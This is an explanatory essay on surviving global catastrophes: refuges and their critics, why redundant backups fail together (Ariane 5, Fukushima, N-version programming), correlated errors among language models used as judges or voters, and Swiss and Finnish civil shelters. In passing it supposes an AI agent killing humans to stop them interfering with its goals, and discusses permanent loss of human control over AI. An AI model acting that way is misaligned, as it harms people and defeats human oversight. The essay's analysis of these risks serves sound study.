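# Resilience, Redundancy and Refuges: How Far Surviving a Catastrophe Can Complement Preventing It

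## Prevention, response and resilience: the basic ideas

In the study of global catastrophes, resilience is the ability to survive and recover from events on the scale of a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a large asteroid impact. Most work on these dangers tries to prevent them, through arms control, laboratory safety or asteroid tracking. Work on resilience assumes that some of these efforts will fail. Its tools include food stocks, seed vaults, backup copies of data, and refuges, which are places designed or well suited to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe and help recovery afterwards. All of them depend on redundancy, which means having more copies or paths than a system needs, and which helps little if one cause can destroy every copy.

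Governments have dug shelters since the Cold War, but economists and philosophers, several of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote most of the theory of refuges after 2007. They disagree about how much refuges would achieve.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response stops a catastrophe that has started before it becomes global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. For infectious disease, safety rules that keep a dangerous virus inside a laboratory are prevention, and quarantine after the first cases is response. A remote community that grows its own food and is never exposed to the virus adds to resilience. The layers overlap, because one measure can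 help at more than one stage.

In AI policy, "resilience" has a wider meaning than in the three-layer scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts screening DNA orders as a resilience measure, although it would be prevention in that scheme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise puts monitoring and response under "societal resilience". Refuges belong to resilience in the scheme's narrower sense.

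For any single danger, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write the probability of extinction within some period, say by 2100, as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Refuges affect only e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, so p is 0.1%. Refuges that halved e would lower p to 0.05%, as would halving c or g. But with refuges, the chance of a global catastrophe, c × g, would still be 2%, and everyone outside them would be as exposed as before. Better prevention or response would protect those people too, which matters when a government has to split a budget between the layers.

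Nobody knows e precisely, but a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives a rough indication. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9% and 1%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests an e of about 0.3 for the experts and 0.1 for the superforecasters. The tournament also counted any world population below 5,000 as extinction, even if the only survivors were 150 people in a refuge who went on to repopulate the planet.

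### Five ways to defeat resilience

A global catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by leaving survivors who cannot keep the species going. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three direct routes (ubiquity, vector and agency) and two indirect ones (habitat and capability).

| Route | How it leads to extinction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | The harm is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be | A gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet |
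| Vector | People carry the harm with them to everyone else | A very deadly pandemic with a long incubation period |
| Agency | Someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone | An AI agent that kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support human life | An asteroid impact whose dust stops crops from growing for many years |
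| Capability | Society permanently loses an ability on which its long-term survival depends | A collapse of civilisation with no recovery, after which some later disaster kills the survivors |

Nuclear war could cause extinction in different ways. A war that blocks out the sun threatens extinction through loss of habitat, while one that leaves the climate tolerable but permanently wrecks industry threatens it through loss of capability. People in a shelter would need years of food to survive the first kind of war. After the second, they would need skills and enough other people to put them to use.

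Isolation works well against harms that spread through a vector, such as a virus, and self-sufficient shelters can help people survive a ruined habitat for as long as supplies last. Against harms that cover the whole Earth, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look to eventual settlements on other planets. Deliberate attackers are harder to guard against because, unlike a virus, they can search for survivors, anticipate a survival plan and work around it. Keeping a refuge secret then matters as much as fortifying it, and is hard to do against a capable enemy.

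### Why a few survivors could matter so much

The modern case for refuges starts from the difference between losing nearly everyone and losing everyone. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, argues that preventing even a very unlikely extinction event can be worth a great deal, because all future human lives are at stake. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, roughly estimates that trillions of people are still to come if humanity lasts about ten million years, which Jebari takes as average for a successful mammal species. A catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity may leave that future possible.

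Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that groups of about seventy people seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. His working assumption is that recovery would need at least one hundred survivors living close together. Once their descendants were farming and growing at the pace of past farmers, he expects them to regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years, which he regards as a small delay on a cosmic scale.

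Hanson also built a simple model of when refuges could matter at all. For many kinds of disaster the chance of an event more severe than s follows a power law:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

The constant k sets how common such events are, and α sets how quickly the large ones become rare. For deaths in war α is about 0.41. That is low enough for most of the expected deaths to come from the few largest wars, provided the law still holds at sizes nobody has observed. What happens near the point of extinction depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they differ little, a disaster either leaves a large population or kills everyone, and on the war figures an event of the second kind has a chance of roughly one in a thousand per year. If they differ a lot, the number of deaths D approaches the total population T gradually:

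1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For a very severe disaster, the number of survivors is then close to T²/S, so a disaster twice as strong still leaves half as many people alive. In this version, the yearly chance that fewer than 100 people survive is about one in 500,000. Halving the number of people needed for recovery would cut the rate of extinction from such events by about a quarter.

Refuges are useful only in the version of Hanson's analysis where people differ a lot, because only there can a disaster leave humanity just short of the minimum. But extinction is also about five hundred times rarer in that version. In the other version, Hanson concludes, there is little point in preparing for extinction and the only hope is to prevent the largest disasters. Hanson calls the analysis "very crude and initial", and its figures are best read as an illustration.

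Advocates of refuges disagree about what to put inside them. Hanson would fill a refuge with existing hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since one hundred people cannot run an industrial economy and their machines would soon break down. Jebari wants solar cells, hydroponics and manufacturing equipment, so that survivors could rebuild industry without the easily mined fuels that earlier generations have already burned. His refuge would house about 150 people underground, with food and power for decades. Crews would rotate every year or so, after some weeks in quarantine, so that healthy people would already be inside when a catastrophe began. The refuge is meant to guard against disasters that nobody has foreseen. Jebari borrows this idea from engineers, who add safety barriers because they expect systems to fail in ways they cannot predict.

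Jebari bases his cost estimate on a large missile submarine, at $2 billion, and allows that a refuge might cost ten times as much. That is between $13 million and $130 million for each person inside. This is a very expensive way to save the lives of people now alive, so the argument rests almost entirely on the value of future generations. Readers who give little weight to people who do not yet exist have little reason to accept it.

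### Beckstead's objections

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, replied to all three advocates. He grants that future generations may matter enormously and asks whether refuges would really protect them. Building one, he argues, is a bet that three things will all turn out true:

- a global catastrophe occurs;
- the people in the refuge survive it;
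- those people can then help civilisation recover in a way that people outside could not, at least without their help.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies a similar standard to space settlements. Their backers would have to show that a settlement offers a benefit against a specific threat, after comparing it with feasible alternatives.

Beckstead then sorts the catastrophes that other writers had proposed. In "overkill" cases, the people in the refuge die as well. He includes alien invasion and runaway AI here, since a powerful hostile force could easily find survivors, along with physics accidents that destroy the planet. "Underkill" cases leave so many people and resources that nobody needs the refuge. His example is earthquakes, on which he contradicts Hanson. Hanson's power law allows for earthquakes that kill most of humanity,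 but rock breaks before it can store that much energy, and the maximum possible magnitude is not far above 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe. Another group, in which he includes climate change and nearby supernovae, does lasting damage to the environment, and a shelter does not solve that because people must eventually leave it.

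The case for refuges is strongest for a catastrophe that only the people inside them would survive. Beckstead considers two candidates, the first of which is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. The second is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing would turn into radioactive cobalt-60 and could, in theory, keep the surface deadly for decades. He doubts both scenarios. A pandemic would have to reach the most isolated people on Earth, which would take a special effort. No public record shows that anyone has built a cobalt bomb, and its fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everyone.

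Salotti (2023), in *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction*, adds a candidate that Beckstead had classified differently, a giant comet from the outer solar system. Such a comet could arrive with very little warning and kill everything on the surface, while people underground might last for decades.

Beckstead is more open to refuges in the two remaining groups. In a food crisis after a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war, a refuge would add almost nothing to the world's stock of food, but its isolation might help. If there were enough food for some people but not for all, fighting or equal sharing could leave everyone short, and a secret, well-stocked group might escape that. In a social collapse, many people with useful skills would survive outside the refuge but be scattered. A refuge might be the only place where people, food and skills were together and in working order.

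His other objection is that the world already has refuges, though nobody planned them as such. A new refuge has to improve on all of them. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, which typically carried more than 100 people and could stay underwater for over 90 days. Several governments keep bunkers so they can keep functioning in an emergency, and Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population. More than 100 peoples live without modern infrastructure and have little contact with outsiders who might infect them.

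Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014), a funder's review of an earlier version of this work, found the pessimistic conclusion persuasive. I think it mostly is for the catastrophes on Beckstead's list, but the existing refuges have gaps. A submarine must surface within months, and Beckstead questions whether its crew would have the right mix of men and women to repopulate the world. Isolated peoples might survive a pandemic but, as he concedes, never rebuild an industrial society. None of these groups could survive if the Earth's surface stayed lethal for years.

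Beckstead is least convincing on disasters that nobody has thought of. He expects them to follow the same pattern as the known ones, but he infers this from a short list of imagined scenarios, and Jebari's main point was that such lists are incomplete. Beckstead also considers only one catastrophe at a time, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would cause alone.

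### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

The formula p = c × g × e counts only extinction, but humanity could lose its future in other ways. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes, none of which automatically brings about another. Extinction leaves no humans. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps in comfort, but without any meaningful influence over the future or any realistic way to regain it.

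Refuges help most against extinction, because a hundred survivors may be enough to prevent it. They help less against collapse, because there would be survivors anyway. Those survivors would lack the scale and coordination that a modern economy needs, and a single refuge could provide only a small start towards rebuilding them.

Refuges do almost nothing against a permanent loss of control over AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which nobody controls the AI systems and regaining control would require extreme sacrifices or be impossible. He notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction and could instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. People in a bunker would then survive but have no more say over events than anyone else.

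Such a loss may also come without a disaster. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of these permanent outcomes into the part that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the part that does not. A refuge can reduce only the first part, because gradual delegation gives nobody a reason to go inside.

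## Backups that fail together: software, rockets and reactors

A refuge is a backup for the rest of humanity, and engineers know a good deal about how backups fail. The case for installing backups rests on arithmetic. Suppose a pump fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If a second pump fails equally often, but for unrelated reasons, both will fail only 1 time in 10,000. In general, if n copies fail independently, each with probability q, they all fail with probability qⁿ.

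The formula holds only if the copies are independent. One flood can disable both pumps, and one delivery of bad fuel can stop both engines. When a shared cause makes several supposedly independent copies fail, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Software is especially prone to such failures. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers at once.

### The beta-factor model

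The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s for reactor safety systems. It divides the failures of each copy into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every copy at once, and the rest occur independently. The probability that all n copies fail is then roughly:

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the results look like this:

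| Copies | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

The second pump is still well worth having, although both now fail together about once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 10,000. The third adds almost nothing, because extra pumps can't reduce the risk below βq, which is 1 in 1,000 here. After the second pump, it makes more sense to spend money on reducing β, for example by moving the pumps into separate buildings.

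Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns, and they commonly use values between about 1% and 10%. It is harder to estimate for rare disasters because nobody has such records. The model is also crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Machines that wear out tend to do so at different times, so assuming they fail independently can be a fair approximation. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults are different. Two copies of one program contain the same ones. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed a way round this called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side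 by side, and the system acts on the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen geometric conditions and determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had passed several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

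The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so the faults did not arise simply because the students had the same teacher.

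Voting still helped a great deal. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two experimenters report that groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with an average of about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on close to one input in a million.

The *Reply* answers Avizienis and three of his former students, who had argued that the experiment did not test N-version programming properly because its student programmers had followed no common development rules, tested too little and written a small program. In the critics' own study, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six different languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

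Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, not faults. Two different faults can break two programs on the same input, and the UCLA study had not reported how often that happened. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which likewise found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. This evidence seems decisive on the narrow question of independence. The critics had a better case that the experiments were unrealistic, since students wrote all of these programs and none was large, but Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested.

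### Why people who never meet make the same mistakes

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why separate work does not guarantee separate failures. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work in complete isolation, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

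P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. But the variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, and in real problems some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of inputs are trivial and that half of all programmers get the remaining 1% wrong. An average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher.

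In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions deciding by majority vote would bring the system below one failure in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. If more than half of programmers get a certain input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

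Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed with deliberately different methods. The variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions could fail together less often than independence predicts if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

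It is unclear how often anyone achieves this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diversity brings some gain but no agreement on how much. Testing cannot settle the question at the highest levels of safety either. In practice, American aviation rules allow critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence in that range.

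### Ariane 5: the same error in both units

The first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency (ESA) launched on 4 June 1996, carried two inertial reference systems, the units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was ready to take over. They were identical and ran the same software, which engineers had carried over from the smaller Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what went wrong:

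1. A routine for aligning the units before launch continued to run after lift-off. Ariane 4 had once needed this, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit format into which the software was converting it.
3. The software had no protection against this error, so the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit did the same within a tenth of a second.
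4. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as real flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had never happened.
5. The rocket veered off course and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system at a height of about 3,700 metres.

In the beta-factor model, β for this fault was 1, so a third or fourth identical unit would have shut down as well. Relying on the backup also made the error worse. The engineers had planned mainly for random hardware faults, for which it is sensible to turn off the faulty unit and switch to the other. Here that rule turned a harmless error in an unnecessary routine into a complete loss of guidance. The remedies in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include more realistic tests and a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data.

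### Fukushima: the same flood in every basement

The backups at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had their location in common. Three of the plant's six reactors were running when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, and all three shut down automatically. But a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and pumps have to carry it away for days.

The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. Roughly 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site, where reactors 1 to 4 stood only 10 metres above sea level. The water wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators. It also flooded the generators, many of which were in basements, and the switchboards that distributed their power. At reactors 1 and 2 it disabled the batteries too. Only one of the site's thirteen emergency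 generators could still supply power. Over the following days, the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

For a dozen independent generators that each fail 1% of the time, the formula qⁿ gives a joint failure rate of 10⁻²⁴. At Fukushima Daiichi, the actual risk was the chance of a tsunami large enough to disable the generators together. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but had not raised its defences by 2011.

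The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of seawater and belonged to reactor 6, which stood on slightly higher ground. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, and both reached a safe shutdown. Two other air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but they were useless because the flood had reached their switchboards.

### Can extra backups make things worse?

In all these cases redundancy achieved less than the simple formula predicted. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can even reduce safety. He gave three reasons. Additional parts make a system more complicated and may interact in ways nobody foresaw. People take less care when they think somebody else will catch their mistakes, which Sagan calls shirking. Managers who feel protected may also run the system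 closer to its limits. With guards, there is the further risk that each new one might help a thief.

Shirking is the easiest of these to quantify. If one inspector misses 10% of faults, two equally careful and independent inspectors would together miss 1%. If each relies on the other and becomes careless, they do worse than a single careful inspector only when each misses more than about 32% of faults, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1. Carelessness would therefore have to roughly triple each inspector's error rate before adding the second did harm, which is possible but seems unlikely. Shared blind spots would lower that threshold.

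The two accidents give Sagan some support. Ariane's designers probably would not have designed a unit to shut itself down if it had been the only one on board. In Japan, official safety guidance from 1990 did not require plants to plan for a long loss of power, on the grounds that operators could be expected to restore the grid connection or repair the emergency generators. That is close to the overconfidence Sagan describes. But neither accident shows that fewer backups would have been safer, and Fukushima would still have melted down with only one generator in a basement.

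Famous accidents are also a biased sample, because a backup that works rarely leads to an inquiry. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17 even though failures were far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting beats a single version on average as long as no input makes more than half of programmers' versions fail. Sagan's argument is best read as a warning about people and complexity, and it applies most strongly when people use a backup as an excuse to neglect the original.

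### Language models that share their mistakes

AI developers now rely on similar redundancy when they have one language model check another or take a majority vote among several. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

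Comparing shared errors with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect from each pair. They also measured how differently the models write by testing how well a compression program shrank their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar of their 38 models scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers and the most different scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore reduced the excess agreement by only about half.

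Newer and better models do not escape the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but the average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

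For these three models it gives 1.4. The result stays below 1/ρ, or about 1.8, no matter how many judges with the same correlation join the panel. β sets the same kind of limit for pumps.

Copies of one model do even worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they were no more accurate than one copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

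A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single voter. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They obtained 48 working programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task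 required the smallest circle containing them.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting is good at removing such outliers, but it did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

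*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code that twelve somewhat older language models wrote for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the share fell to 24%.

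Some pairs of models, however, may make nearly independent errors on some tasks. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of eight weaker models all correlated above 0.85 with one another, though the test had only 62 questions. It is also unclear why models' errors overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that similar training text could cause the overlap, but so could the questions themselves or mistakes in the answer key. If the answer key is at fault, some of the measured overlap is not real.

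### What distance and diversity can buy

Distance protects against causes with a limited reach, such as a fire, a flood or a bomb. A few metres of extra height helped save reactors 5 and 6. But if a fault is built into every copy, separating them doesn't help, and Ariane's two units would have failed together even on different continents. The right value of β therefore depends on the danger. For two refuges on opposite sides of the world, it is close to zero for an earthquake and close to one for a dust cloud that darkens the whole planet for longer than their food lasts.

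Diversity of design protects against internal faults only as far as the designs really differ, and superficial changes are often not enough. Ron and colleagues found the same mistake in programs written by different companies' agents and in all three programming languages, and Nogueira and colleagues found that rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Diversity can also reduce performance, because the alternative designs may be worse at the job. When Hossain and colleagues added eight other models, most of them much weaker, to their three best judges, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.4 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 93.3% to 91.5%.

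Different designs can also help raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. This works for trains because a stopped train is safe. A rocket in flight cannot stop safely, and neither can the air supply in a sealed shelter.

These figures come from random accidents or ordinary test questions, so they understate the risk from a deliberate attacker. An attacker can look for the input on which versions are most likely to fail, the one with the highest θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and use it every time. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, and an attacker would naturally search there. Backups that fail together once in 1,000 random emergencies could fail together every time against an attacker who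 has found a weakness they share.

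## Public shelters and island nations in nuclear war and pandemics

Switzerland has underground shelter space for roughly its whole population, and Finland for about four-fifths. Both countries built these shelters for war, and the shelters could save many lives in a nuclear one. But they protect people for only days or weeks, while soot from burning cities could ruin harvests for years. Researchers who study that longer danger look to remote island nations that grow more food than they eat. Islands can also close their borders to a pandemic, as several did in 1918 and 2020.

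### Swiss and Finnish shelters

Swiss law requires a shelter place near home for every resident. Under the *Bevölkerungs- und Zivilschutzgesetz*, the federal civil protection act, people who build housing must include a shelter if their municipality has too few places, and otherwise pay a fee that helps fund public shelters and renovations. The duty to build dates from 1963. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters* (2023) counts 370,000 shelters with about nine million places, though they are unevenly spread. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*, the canton of Bern has places for 107% of its residents and Geneva for only 76%.

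The best-known type of shelter is a basement room with a blast door and a reinforced concrete shell. The shell must withstand at least 10 tonnes per square metre, or 1 bar, so the building above can collapse on it without crushing the people inside. The shelter offers little protection against a direct hit. A fan, which the occupants can crank by hand if the power fails, draws in outside air. In a nuclear, biological or chemical attack they can connect a filter, and the fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside so that unfiltered air can't leak in. Each person gets one square metre of floor, and thirty people share a dry toilet.

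The authorities do not stock these shelters with food, so people have to bring their own. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* cites official advice to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person at home. According to the same source, people could technically stay inside for weeks, but current plans are for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

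Finland has a similar system. It made shelters compulsory under apartment blocks and office buildings in the 1950s, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). The Rescue Act, available in English on the state's legal database, Finlex, now requires a shelter for most new homes and workplaces with at least 1,200 square metres of floor space, or 1,500 for factories and warehouses. *Preparedness in their blood*, an article from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, puts the shelters' total capacity at about 4.8 million people. One of them is a Helsinki swimming hall that can hold nearly 4,000 people once staff have drained the pools.

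Finland's technical standards are close to Switzerland's. According to Laitila's *Civil defense shelters in Finland*, the doors and valves of a standard shelter must withstand a pressure of 1 bar, and the shelter must have filters and hand cranks. Helsinki, like the Swiss government, advises households to store a week's food. Sweden has shelter places for about seven million people and does not supply food in them either. MCF's *Good to know about civil defence shelters* says people should expect to be able to stay for at least three days.

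Both systems depend on warning, because in peacetime people use the shelters as cellars, car parks or sports halls. Swiss owners have five days to get a shelter ready and Finnish owners have 72 hours. A Finnish Interior Ministry study of 245 inspection records, reported by IEU Monitoring (2025), found a small number of shelters that could not be ready in time, for instance because a sewer valve needed repair. The City of Espoo's *Civil defence* explains that in many cases the authorities' first choice would be to move people to a safer area rather than into shelters.

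Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived official interest in shelters. Finland completed a national shelter inventory the following year. Switzerland revised its rules from 1 January 2026, and the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025) sets out the changes. Extensions and conversions now count as new buildings, so they trigger the duty to build a shelter or pay a fee. In areas short of places, authorities can require shelters even in residential buildings with fewer than 38 rooms. The fee has risen to 1,400 Swiss francs per place, in line with the current cost of adding a shelter to a new building. Much of the work is maintenance, since some fans and filters are over forty years old and have reached the end of their service life. In September 2026 the Swiss Federal Council's *Comprehensive approach to security* (2026) made stronger resilience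 one of three priorities for national security.

A place in a Swiss shelter costs 1,400 francs, several thousand times less than Jebari's lowest estimate for his proposed refuge, about $13 million per person. Swiss shelters don't have farms, power plants or decades' worth of food. They are a good way to protect millions of people from bombs and fallout, but they do little for the long-term survival of the species.

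### Bunkers for governments

Swiss law distinguishes public shelters from command posts, facilities for rescue units and protected hospitals. The federal government pays for much of the construction and renewal of this second group, and expects to need about 220 million francs over fifteen years from 2027 to renew the ones it keeps. In November 2026, *Marode Bunker* (Crucitti, 2026) reported a federal plan to spend up to 1.5 billion francs on hospitals for wartime, after decades of neglect.

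During the Cold War, Britain prepared an underground headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire, later known as Burlington, where about 4,000 officials could run the country for up to three months. The United States built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, and relied on secrecy to protect it. The government gave up the bunker after the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

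These bunkers are meant to ensure that some officials survive to govern. They are better supplied than public shelters, but only for a selected few, and an enemy has much more reason to attack them than to attack an apartment block's cellar. Officials who survived could organise rationing and repairs, which might save many people outside. But after three months the bunkers too would need food from outside.

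### Two weeks of fallout, years of soot

Shelters can get by with short stays because the radiation from fallout weakens quickly. A standard approximation is:

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

Here R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and t is the number of hours since then. The rate falls to about a hundredth of R₁ after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. Swissinfo gives 14 days as the usual design limit for Swiss shelters and attributes it to this decay. Close to a large explosion at ground level, a thousandth of R₁ could still be dangerous, but in most places people could at least leave their shelters for short periods.

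According to the theory of nuclear winter, soot could last much longer. If nuclear weapons set whole cities on fire, the heat might carry smoke many kilometres up. Sunlight would then warm the soot and lift it higher, into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. It could dim the sun for years, cooling the ground, reducing rainfall and shortening the growing season.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), writing in the journal *Nature Food*, combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain. They looked at five possible wars between India and Pakistan and one between the United States, its allies and Russia:

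| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons used | Direct deaths, millions | People without food after two years, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

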